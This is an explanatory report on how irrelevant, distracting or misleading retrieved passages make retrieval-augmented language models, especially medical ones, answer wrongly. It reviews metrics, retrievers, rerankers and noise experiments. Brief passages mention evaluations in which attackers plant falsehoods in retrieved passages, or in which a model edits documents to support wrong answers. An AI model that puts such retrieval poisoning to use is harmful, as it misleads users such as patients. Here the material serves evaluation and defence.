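# How irrelevant or misleading retrieved passages turn a language model's correct answers into wrong ones

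## What does it mean for a retrieved passage to flip a correct answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A RAG system searches a document collection for passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Without these passages, the model gives a closed-book answer, which draws only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Developers have tried RAG in medicine for answering clinical questions, screening patients for trials, triage and diagnosis.

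A model sometimes answers a question correctly closed-book but wrongly once retrieved passages are in the prompt. This is a harmful flip. The passages are meant to correct or complete what the model would otherwise have written, and when they correct a wrong closed-book answer, the change is a repair.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) give two good reasons to accept some risk of flips. First, guidelines and drug information keep changing after a model's training ends, and models have struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Second, clinicians need sources they can check, and a model that supplies its own references may invent them. In a sample checked by hand, the team could not confirm the existence of 77% of the references that Llama-3.1-8B produced from outside its retrieved passages.

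### One question through the system

One of the patient questions in that study was "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark on over-the-counter painkillers, lists the dosing rules for Advil, a brand of ibuprofen: one 200 mg tablet every four to six hours, two tablets if one does not work, and at most six tablets (1,200 mg) in 24 hours. A careful answer therefore starts from 200 mg.

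Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders split their documents into passages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a small collection of 123 documents (14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements), split into chunks of at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neighbouring chunks overlapped by 20%, so a cut was less likely to separate a rule from its exceptions. Kim and colleagues searched a far larger collection, with 23.9 million articles from the biomedical database PubMed and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, as well as textbooks and clinical guidelines.

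An embedding model then converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the Advil question arrives, the system converts it the same way. The retriever scores and ranks passages by how close their lists are to the question's, usually using cosine similarity. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. The k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, go into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer. Kim and colleagues set k at 16.

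A retriever ranks passages relative to each other, so some will always come out on top even if nothing in the collection answers the question, and the basic pipeline has no step to check for this. For the Advil question, the retriever returned several studies that had used 400 mg as the standard single adult dose in bioequivalence and safety trials, although the dose researchers choose for a trial is a poor guide to the smallest dose worth trying first. Given these passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose. Kim and colleagues call this an overstatement and think the repeated figure probably caused it.

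In another of their cases, GPT-4o without passages judged a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With passages, its answer flipped to abnormal, apparently because one of them put the upper limit at 25 ng/mL, a limit that did not fit the context of the question.

### Unrelated, distracting and misleading passages

A gold passage contains the correct answer, as the dosing label would for the Advil question. The passages that can make a correct answer wrong differ in how closely they relate to the question and in the claims they contain.

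An unrelated passage is about a different subject from the question, as an abstract about cataract surgery would be here. Researchers often insert such text on purpose. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* compared answers given with no context, the abstract that held the answer, the top three PubMed results, or a random abstract as a negative control.

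A distracting passage is close to the question's subject but does not contain the answer. The 400 mg trials fit this description. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives another example. When asked who plays Jason on the television series *General Hospital*, the model Llama-2-13B answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett.

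A misleading passage states or supports a wrong answer. An invented example is a web page that recommends 800 mg of Advil as a first dose. To produce such passages for a medical benchmark, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, had a model edit real documents as little as possible until they supported an incorrect answer. A misleading passage can also be true. An upper limit of 25 ng/mL may be correct in the setting the passage describes and still support the wrong verdict on the patient in question.

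The line between unrelated and distracting passages is not sharp. When Kim and colleagues asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of that name, and Llama-3.1-8B described the character. These passages are unrelated to the question's subject, but they were retrieved because their words matched it, as distracting passages are.

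Names for unhelpful retrieved text also vary. Yoran and colleagues call it "irrelevant context", Ngo and colleagues call it "noise documents", and Gao, Xiao and colleagues, in *Not All Citations Are Equal*, call it "retrieval noise". Others use "distracting passages". In this report, "post-retrieval noise" means unhelpful text that reaches the prompt. A useless document that stays at rank 500 doesn't count, because it never reaches the prompt and so does no damage.

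An irrelevant passage in the prompt can affect an answer without flipping it. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone, describes a question about rapid weight gain and headache, which called for urgent care. The assistant's answer included material from a passage about itching but still advised seeking urgent care.

### The four outcomes

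To count flips, an evaluator asks the same model the same questions with and without retrieval and scores each answer as right or wrong. Each question then falls into one of four cells. The numbers below come from an invented test of 1,000 questions.

| | Right with RAG | Wrong with RAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 620 (kept) | 80 (harmful flips) | 700 |
| Wrong closed-book | 90 (repairs) | 210 (still wrong) | 300 |
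| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

Retrieval changed the correctness of 170 answers. Of the 700 questions the model had answered correctly without retrieval, it answered 80 (11.4%) incorrectly with it. It also corrected 90 wrong answers, so accuracy rose from 70% to 71%. Those two accuracy figures alone would make retrieval seem slightly helpful and otherwise of little effect.

The totals cannot show this, because they fix only the difference between repairs and flips. Ten repairs and no flips would also raise accuracy from 70% to 71%, and so would 300 repairs and 290 flips. Any number of flips from 0 to 290 fits the same pair of accuracies. Published averages have the same limitation. For example, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* that retrieval typically improved biomedical answers by no more than 1–2 points, which is compatible with very few flips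 or a great many.

Some researchers do count repaired and corrupted answers separately. *Return or Revise?* (2026) studies a retrieval-augmented system that can either return a draft answer or revise it. This comparison is slightly different but has the same four outcomes. With a retriever called DPR, revision repaired 9.32% of drafts and corrupted 3.05%, a net gain of 6.27 points. The other set-ups had larger net gains but still corrupted about 3% of drafts.

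These percentages are shares of all drafts, and the choice of denominator changes how serious a result looks. The flip rate, f, is the share of correct closed-book answers that become wrong, and the repair rate, r, is the share of wrong ones that become right. In the invented test, f is 80/700, or 11.4%, and r is 90/300, or 30%. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "no-degradation rate", the share of all cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the one without. The model in the invented test would score 92% on this measure. A model that got every question wrong closed-book would score 100%, because it had no correct answers that retrieval could flip. Across 1,500 general-knowledge questions, all 11 models that Cao and colleagues tested scored above 80%, but Mistral-Large failed to preserve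 its closed-book performance on about 14% of the questions.

*RAGFlip* (2026), a more extreme case, examines what happens when developers replace one retriever with another. Its "negative flips" are changes in the search results, where the old retriever found a relevant passage and the new one does not. The old retriever was BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It had put a relevant passage in its top ten for 6,484 questions. BGE, a newer retriever based on embeddings, lost that passage for 143 of them. Before the switch, the language model had answered only 24 of those 143 questions correctly, and all 24 answers became wrong. Those 24 answers are 0.37% of the 6,484 questions, 16.8% of the 143 search failures, or 100% of the previously correct answers among those failures.

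### The break-even point

Whether retrieval raises accuracy overall depends on how much there is to repair and how much there is to lose. Let a be closed-book accuracy, as a fraction. Repairs can come only from the wrong answers, so they add (1 − a)r to accuracy. Flips can come only from the right ones, so they subtract af. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)r − af = r − a(r + f).

Retrieval helps if (1 − a)r exceeds af, or equivalently if a is below r/(r + f), and hurts if a is above that point. With the invented rates, the break-even point is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.114), or about 72%, so the model with 70% closed-book accuracy is just below it. If both rates stay fixed and only closed-book accuracy varies, the results per 1,000 questions are as follows.

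| Closed-book accuracy | Repairs | Harmful flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 34 | +17.6 points |
| 50% | 150 | 57 | +9.3 points |
| 70% | 90 | 80 | +1.0 point |
| 80% | 60 | 91 | −3.1 points |
| 90% | 30 | 103 | −7.3 points |

The same retriever, with the same tendency to mislead, can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's. At 90% closed-book accuracy, the repair rate must be more than nine times the flip rate for retrieval to improve overall accuracy.

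Closed-book accuracy also varies a lot across benchmarks for a single model. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured it on six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.2% on SQuAD and 65.6% on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. It scored above 91% on CounterFact and NQ-Swap, which test how models handle factual conflicts. At the invented rates, retrieval would raise accuracy on SQuAD and TriviaQA and lower it on CounterFact and NQ-Swap.

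The formula holds exactly for any one test, but using it to predict the result of another test assumes that r and f stay the same, and they probably won't. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong may be ones for which good passages are hard to find, which would lower r. A strong model may also be harder to mislead, which would lower f. These two changes would move the break-even point in opposite directions, so both rates need measuring for each model, collection and type of question.

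### What a fair count needs

Both arms of the comparison must use the same model. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* mainly compared a customised GPT that had access to a German guideline on oral cancer with other models that did not, using questions from the guideline. A gap between them could come from the guideline or from the models, so the researchers also queried each base model with and without access to the guideline. The wording of the instructions, the scoring and the sampling settings should also be the same in both arms.

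Control arms need checking too. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often a model adopts falsehoods that an attacker has planted in its retrieved passages. In an earlier version, an off-by-one error meant that the baseline, which was supposed to be clean, always contained one corrupted passage. The new version reran the experiment with no corrupted passages in the baseline, and added a closed-book arm and an arm with irrelevant passages.

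A correct answer can also flip by chance, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. The same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without retrieval. If each question is run once each way, about 10% of the correct closed-book answers will still turn wrong and look like harmful flips. That is close to the 11.4% in the earlier example.

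An evaluator can estimate this background by running the closed-book arm twice and counting how many right answers turn wrong between the two runs, then checking whether adding passages produces more losses than that. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) applied similar reasoning to multiple-choice tests, comparing the answers that changed when the options were reordered with those that changed when the question was repeated. Reordering clearly changed more answers than repetition for only one model, gpt-6-luna. *RAGFlip* used control samples of the same size as its sets of search failures. Correct answers turned wrong in 16.8% of BGE's search failures and in 6.3% of the controls, so the failures did cause harm, but less than the 16.8% figure suggests.

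Some studies, including the one by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, have the model always pick the most likely next word. This removes most of the randomness between runs, but it doesn't show whether the model would have given a lost answer nearly every time or only barely favoured it.

Statistical tests should also use the paired outcomes. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used for some of their comparisons, considers only the questions whose result changed and tests whether repairs and flips are equally likely. For 90 repairs and 80 flips, the p-value is about 0.5, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. For ten repairs and no flips, the same gain has a p-value of about 0.002. The first p-value is high because the repairs and flips nearly cancelled, so it is not evidence that retrieval left the answers unchanged.

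Scoring answers as right or wrong suits multiple-choice questions better than long medical replies, which can be partly wrong. Kim and colleagues had experts score long answers in two ways. The stricter rule counted a whole response as wrong if it contained any factual error, and the other measured the share of its statements that were correct. A single new error would flip a correct answer under the strict rule but only slightly lower its score under the other, so flip rates from studies with different rules are hard to compare.

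Abstentions, replies that decline to answer, need to be counted separately from wrong answers. Ngo and colleagues gave models an extra option, "Insufficient Information", and the models mostly chose it when none of the supplied documents was useful. Accuracy treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer, but the two are very different for a patient asking about a dose. If 30 of the 80 lost answers in the invented test were abstentions, accuracy with RAG would still be 71%, but the harmful flip rate would fall from 11.4% to 7.1%.

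Leaving abstentions out altogether also makes a test less representative of actual use. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding RAG slightly lowered the scores of two models, which sometimes abstained because the guideline excerpts lacked the information. The researchers then removed the questions where a model's response was that the guidelines did not cover the point. Among the remaining questions, retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores on complex ones and lowered them on simple ones. This restricted analysis is a fair test of how the model uses a relevant excerpt, but anyone deciding whether to turn on retrieval will also face questions like those removed.

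## Why does similarity search return passages that look relevant but do not help?

Cosine similarity, the usual score in embedding-based search, is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers pictured as arrows. For a question q and a passage p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|).

To get the top of the fraction, the system multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the products. It then divides by the lengths of both arrows, so that only their directions matter. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

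### What the score rewards

Suppose an embedding had just three numbers that measure how much a text concerns a drug, its dose and its safety. The figures here are invented.

| Text | Drug | Dose | Safety | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: what is the safest dose of this drug? | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Pharmacokinetic study (how the body absorbs and clears the drug) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
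| Safety review that contains the answer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |

For the study, the products add up to 2.1 and the vector lengths are √3 and √2.01, so the cosine similarity is 2.1 / (1.732 × 1.418) = 0.86. The same calculation for the review gives 1.6 / (1.732 × 1.122) = 0.82. The study ranks first even though the question is mainly about safety and the study contains almost nothing on it.

This happens because the formula adds up the matches on each subject, so a close match on two subjects makes up for a near-total gap on the third, and nothing marks safety as essential to the answer. If the question's embedding gave safety twice the weight, as (1, 1, 2), the order would reverse, with 0.95 for the review and 0.63 for the study. In practice, these weights come from the embedding model's training rather than being set by hand. They are hard to read off afterwards because real embeddings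 typically have hundreds of numbers and no single one stands for "safety".

The system computes each passage's embedding before the question arrives, so the same embedding has to serve every possible question. It can record roughly what the passage is about and not much more. Checking whether a passage answers a particular question requires reading the two together, which a plain retriever doesn't do. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between topical relevance, the traditional target of retrieval, and usefulness to the model writing the answer.

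What counts as a high cosine similarity depends on the embedding model, so a score of 0.86 does not mean that a passage is 86% relevant. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) measured the similarity of random pairs of medical transcriptions. The average pair scored 0.67 with BGE-base, a general-purpose embedding model, and 0.25 with BioLORD, a biomedical one. A score of 0.7 would therefore be unremarkable for BGE-base but high for BioLORD.

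### Why clinical questions are hard to match

Retrieval for the Advil question in the previous section failed in much the same way as in the invented example. GPT-4o cited a retrieved pharmacokinetic study that matched the question on drug and single dose but, as Kim and colleagues note, did not address whether the dose was safe.

The Poison Ivy case came from a shared name, and leaving Wikipedia out of the collection would probably have prevented it. That would not have removed the ibuprofen study, which belongs in any medical collection, and on-topic passages like it are the harder problem. In the study that had experts rate the retrieved passages, they judged only about a fifth relevant.

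Kim and colleagues point out that answering a medical question often takes several pieces of evidence, such as the findings that separate one diagnosis from another, and that this evidence may not resemble the question. For example, a description of a feverish child with a rash is similar to passages on any illness that causes both symptoms. The passage that distinguishes between these illnesses may describe a tick bite or a blood count that the question never mentions.

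In one of the paediatric cases, a modified version of the system had the model draft its reasoning first, and the retriever then searched with that draft. The draft favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection, but the correct diagnosis was ehrlichiosis, which ticks transmit. The retriever searched for parvovirus and did not find the evidence for ehrlichiosis, although the passages it returned may well have matched the draft closely.

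Small words can also determine whether a passage applies. *Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026) argues that match scores may only weakly reflect negation, timing, uncertainty and whose condition a note describes. In one example, a patient asked about drug allergies replies "Yes, to ranitidine". An embedding of that reply could reflect the drug but miss the allergy, which is the clinically decisive part. This is a position paper without measurements, so it gives a plausible account of the failure but no estimate of how common it is. It also concerns ColBERT, a type of retriever that compares texts word by word instead of using one list of numbers per passage.

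The same reasoning probably applies to patient group and stage of care, which Remy does not discuss. Dosing advice for adults uses much the same words as dosing advice for children, and the same is true of passages on first treatment and on treatment after a relapse. The prolactin error in the previous section was of this kind.

The way a patient phrases a question can change what a search returns. Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization*, searched Chinese doctor–patient conversations using either a question's short title or its full text. In their example, searching with the full text of a question about the early signs of breast cancer can return conversations about what causes the disease.

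### Measuring distraction

Relevance labels treat all these failures alike, although some irrelevant passages mislead a model far more than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to grade them. They gave a model one question and one passage that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, not from its own knowledge, and to output NO-RESPONSE if the answer wasn't there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

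DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A passage scores near 0 if the model would almost certainly abstain and near 1 if it would almost certainly answer. The score is calculated from the probability the model gives to the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so scoring each passage takes a single pass through the model, without generating any text.

The researchers took general-knowledge questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They searched Wikipedia with the embedding model E5-base, and in some runs a reranker reordered the top 20 results. They kept the 4,700 questions for which the search found at least one relevant passage. To ensure the passages they scored were irrelevant, they removed any that contained the reference answer or that a separate model judged to imply it. They then measured distraction on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters,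 from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families.

For every retrieval method and every model, irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting on average than those lower down. Searches designed to rank passages containing the answer highest also tended to rank the most misleading irrelevant passages highly.

In one example, the question was when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer was April 2005. The retriever returned a passage about a later English dub, which aired on the same channel from September 29, 2007. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models. Llama-3.2-3B answered with the 2007 date even when the prompt also contained the gold passage.

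A passage seems to cause this kind of error only if it is close to the question's subject. The team also built a retriever that subtracted a multiple of the answer's embedding from the question's, to find passages related to the question but not to its answer. When they subtracted twice the answer's embedding, the results drifted off the subject and the average distracting effect fell to 0.08. But closeness is not enough. When the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage, those that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting. A passage also seems to need something that could pass for an answer, like the 2007 date.

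The models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting, with high rank correlations between their scores, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage itself. But scores for the same passage could still differ widely between models. One passage written by Claude mentioned, as a popular misconception, that a Willie Nelson song had first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

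The researchers also tested whether a gold passage in the same prompt cancels the effect of a high-scoring distracting passage. They paired gold passages from Natural Questions with either a weak distracting passage (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). They averaged the results over both orders because models can favour text in certain positions.

| Model | Gold passage only (%) | Gold + weak (%) | Gold + hard (%) | Loss with a hard one (points) |
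|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

Adding one hard passage lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, even though the answer was in the prompt. Adding a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. This is good evidence that the score identifies harmful passages. However, the baseline is an answer given with the gold passage rather than a closed-book answer, so these losses are not harmful flip rates.

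The team also used these passages as training material to make models more resistant, which a later section covers.

### Why reranking makes the remaining errors worse

Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker, which reads the question and the passage together, consistently raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in roughly the top five positions. This can happen even if the reranker works as it should and catches near misses that cosine similarity lets through. Selection is enough to raise the average, because the irrelevant passages that still rank highly are the ones the reranker scores as most relevant.

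In a hypothetical search that returns 20 passages, four contain the answer, four are near misses with a distracting effect of 0.9, and twelve are loosely related with an effect of 0.1. Before reranking, the top five holds two answers, one near miss and two loosely related passages. The reranker moves up the passages that look most like answers, so the new top five holds three answers and two near misses. The number of irrelevant passages falls from three to two, but their average distracting effect rises from 0.37 to 0.9. The reranker has removed the irrelevant passages that were easy to reject, and the ones it mistakenly ranks highly tend to mislead the language model too.

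Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the extra answers help. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports, for four pipelines, how many questions had at least one hard distracting passage in the top k and how accurately Qwen-2.5-7B answered when given the passages in ranked order. The results are averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

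| Pipeline | Questions with a hard distracting passage, top 5 (%) | Accuracy, top 5 (%) | Questions with a hard distracting passage, top 10 (%) | Accuracy, top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 37.1 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| BM25 + reranker | 49.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| BGE (embeddings) | 49.8 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| BGE + reranker | 52.7 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 70.2 |

Adding a reranker to BM25 put a hard distracting passage in the top five for 12 more questions in every hundred, but accuracy still rose by 8 points because the passages the model received also contained the answer more often. With BGE, which was already finding most of the answers, the reranker raised accuracy by only half a point. The reranker could only reorder the first 25 results, so at k = 25 the share of questions with a hard distracting passage was the same with and without it, at 76.1% for BGE and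 66.5% for BM25. Reranking moves some of the distracting passages already among the candidates up to where the model will read them.

Cuconasu and colleagues found a hard distracting passage in the top ten results for more than 60% of their test questions. They conclude that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy on that share of questions. This goes further than the count, which includes questions whether or not the model answered them wrongly.

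Better retrieval would help more if the irrelevant passages it returned were less distracting. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage along with either four weakly distracting passages or four strongly distracting ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strongly distracting passages. Standard measures of search quality would give both lists the same score, because they depend only on where the relevant passages rank. A developer who tunes a retriever on such a measure would therefore have no reason to prefer the less distracting list.

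The same team then estimated how much a retriever could gain by avoiding hard distracting passages. For 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, including the biomedical set BioASQ, they picked five of 25 retrieved passages in two ways. Both methods put relevant passages first, then one filled the remaining places by retrieval score and the other with the least distracting passages. With Llama-3.3-70B, the second method raised correct answers from 78.4% to 80.2% and cut wrong ones from 9.5% to 3.0%, with more abstentions making up the difference. No working system could use either method directly, since both require knowing in advance which passages contain the answer. The result suggests that the choice of passages for the remaining places affects the number of wrong answers much more than the number of correct ones.

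Moving good passages to the front still leaves the bad ones in the prompt. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases where a model answered wrongly even though all the gold passages came first. A later section covers filters that remove passages from the prompt.

### What the distracting effect misses

The measure counts failures to abstain, but a model can fail to abstain for a harmless reason. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and given a passage about the Sydney Opera House. If it ignores the passage and answers "Canberra" from memory, it has broken the instruction to use only the passage, but the passage hasn't misled it. The passage's distracting effect would still be close to 1, the same as if the model had answered "Sydney".

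Amiraz and colleagues anticipate this objection. They use the score to rank passages for the same question. They argue that a model that tends to answer a question from memory will do so whichever passage it is given, so the ranking stays the same. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that memory raises all the scores by a similar amount. A passage that names the right people and places might help a model recall the answer, and would then score as more distracting than an unrelated one.

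The defence is weaker for claims that compare different questions. The 0.8 threshold and the share of questions that have a hard distracting passage are both absolute levels. If a model knows the answer to a question, several harmless passages could pass the threshold.

Figures from Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that memory is an unlikely explanation for most of the high scores. If it were the main source, hard distracting passages should be most common where the model knows the most. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 68.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly closed-book, against 44.2% for Natural Questions and 20.4% for PopQA. Yet with BGE and a reranker, only 44.6% of TriviaQA questions had a hard distracting passage in the top ten, against 76.0% for each of the other two datasets. This comparison is rough and doesn't rule memory out, because the datasets differ in other respects, including how many of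 the retrieved passages were relevant.

Poor instruction-following can also inflate the score. Falcon-3-3B often ignored the instruction to abstain whatever the passage was, which partly explains its high scores. Mislabelled passages can inflate the score too. A passage that contains the answer in words the checks failed to recognise would look highly distracting even though it was useful. Such mistakes would be most common at the top of the ranking, so they could create the trend that Amiraz and colleagues report. In a follow-up, Cuconasu and colleagues used a stronger judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and took particular care not to mislabel useful passages. They found the same trend, which makes mislabelling a less likely explanation.

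More important for this report, the distracting effect makes no comparison with the closed-book answer, so it cannot identify a harmful flip. The measure that Zhang and colleagues use does make the comparison. They define the usefulness of a passage d to a model L on question q as

u = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅)),

which is accuracy with the passage minus accuracy without it. If each answer is simply right or wrong, u is +1 for a repair, −1 for a harmful flip and 0 when nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues studied only the positive cases. Across four models and six datasets, each model did best with the passages that had helped that model in particular, and passages chosen for another model worked less well. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, calls this LLM-specific utility, as opposed to a usefulness that holds for every model.

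This is compatible with the finding that the same passages tend to distract different models. Whether a passage helps depends on what information the model lacks, which varies between models, but whether it looks like an answer depends much less on the model. That finding does not show that the same passages would flip the same answers in different models, because a passage can only flip an answer that the model gets right without retrieval.

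Trappolini and colleagues built a search-quality score that rewards useful passages and subtracts for distracting ones, and it predicted accuracy better than the standard measures did. However, their validation counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage. A right answer from memory therefore counted against the model, which favours any score built on abstention. The improvement was also smallest on BioASQ, the one medical dataset. Averaged over their six models, the new score's correlation with accuracy on BioASQ was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for nDCG, a standard measure. On NoMIRACL, a general-knowledge set, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.43.

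### Do medically trained embeddings do better?

Training embedding models on medical text has had mixed results in helping them capture clinical distinctions that general-purpose embeddings may miss. The results depend heavily on the kind of training.

Mikkelsen compared ten embedding models and BM25 on three sets of 500 documents: medical transcriptions, published case reports and synthetic clinical notes. Each query had one correct document. The score was the average of one divided by that document's rank, so a document in fourth place scored 0.25, and any document outside the top ten scored 0. These are the results for short keyword queries on the two sets of real documents.

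| Model | Training | Transcriptions | Case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | General, for retrieval | 0.768 | 0.460 |
| BGE-base | General, for retrieval | 0.759 | 0.459 |
| MedCPT | Biomedical, for retrieval | 0.624 | 0.569 |
| BioLORD | Biomedical, for similarity | 0.581 | 0.225 |
| BioBERT | Biomedical text only | 0.165 | 0.148 |
| ClinicalBERT | Clinical notes only | 0.129 | 0.046 |
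| BM25 | None (word matching) | 0.694 | 0.881 |

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were trained on a great deal of medical text, but not to give questions and their matching documents similar embeddings. Each model's embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. Random pairs of transcriptions had an average cosine of 0.95 with BioBERT and 0.91 with ClinicalBERT, so a good match can score only slightly higher than a bad one.

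MedCPT, an embedding model trained for retrieval on PubMed search logs, beat the other embedding models on case reports but lost to several general ones on transcriptions. Phrasing the queries as natural sentences instead of keywords raised another model, BioLORD, from a score of 0.225 to 0.884 on case reports.

A second study by Mikkelsen, *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (July 2026), supports the view that the type of training matters more than the medical content. It compared matched models that differed mainly in subject matter or in training objective, and the objective explained the differences in results better. The matched models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not settle the question. Mikkelsen also applied a mathematical correction that spreads the embeddings out, which raised the scores of models without retrieval training by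 0.07 to 0.30 and slightly lowered those of the others.

Mikkelsen drew the benchmark queries from the target documents, which helps to explain BM25's high score on case reports. The benchmarks also measured only how high the right document ranked, so a retriever could score well and still fill the other places with passages that look relevant but do not help. If the reranker result also holds in medicine, a better medical retriever might even return more of them.

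Kim and colleagues come closer to testing the effect on answers. MedCPT, a medical model trained for retrieval, returned the ibuprofen study and the passages on Poison Ivy. When the researchers replaced it with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general-purpose model, the answers did not consistently improve.

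## Do unrelated, contradictory and false passages do different amounts of harm?

How much harm a bad passage does depends partly on what else is in the prompt. If the prompt also contains a gold passage, the model can still read the right answer there. Most of the experiments in this section include a gold passage and, like the gold-passage test in the previous section, do not measure harmful flips.

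### Random documents that seemed to help

Researchers have disagreed about whether unrelated text raises or lowers accuracy. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave four small models the gold passage for each of 10,000 Natural Questions queries, along with passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. They prompted the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to reply NO-RES if no document contained one. They cut off every reply at 15 tokens and ran the models at 4-bit precision, which saves memory by storing the models' numbers less precisely.

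With the gold passage right before the question, four random passages raised MPT-7B's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage but rose to 58.6% with 14. Falcon-7B's accuracy only fell. When the gold passage came first, far from the question, four random passages did much more harm, cutting Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 31.1%.

The widely quoted gain of 35% comes from a different test, in which the prompt might not contain a gold passage. Llama-2-7B answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% when 15 random ones were added, a rise of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% of the starting figure. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped, so the content of the added text did not seem to be the cause. Cuconasu and colleagues found that random passages made the model spread its attention more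 evenly over the prompt, but they did not establish why the added text helped.

Adding one on-topic passage without the answer to a prompt that already included the passage with the answer lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. The researchers suggested retrieving only three to five documents and filling the rest of the prompt with random text.

### What happened when others repeated it

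Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, got nearly the same results with the original set-up. They then tested newer models with more usual settings: they used each model's chat template (the formatting it was trained to expect around a user's message), allowed 100 tokens, and dropped both the five-token limit and the NO-RES option from the prompt. The gold passage was always next to the question. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all models at full precision.

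| Model | Original prompt and cap, gold only | Same, plus 14 random | Revised settings, gold only | Same, plus 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

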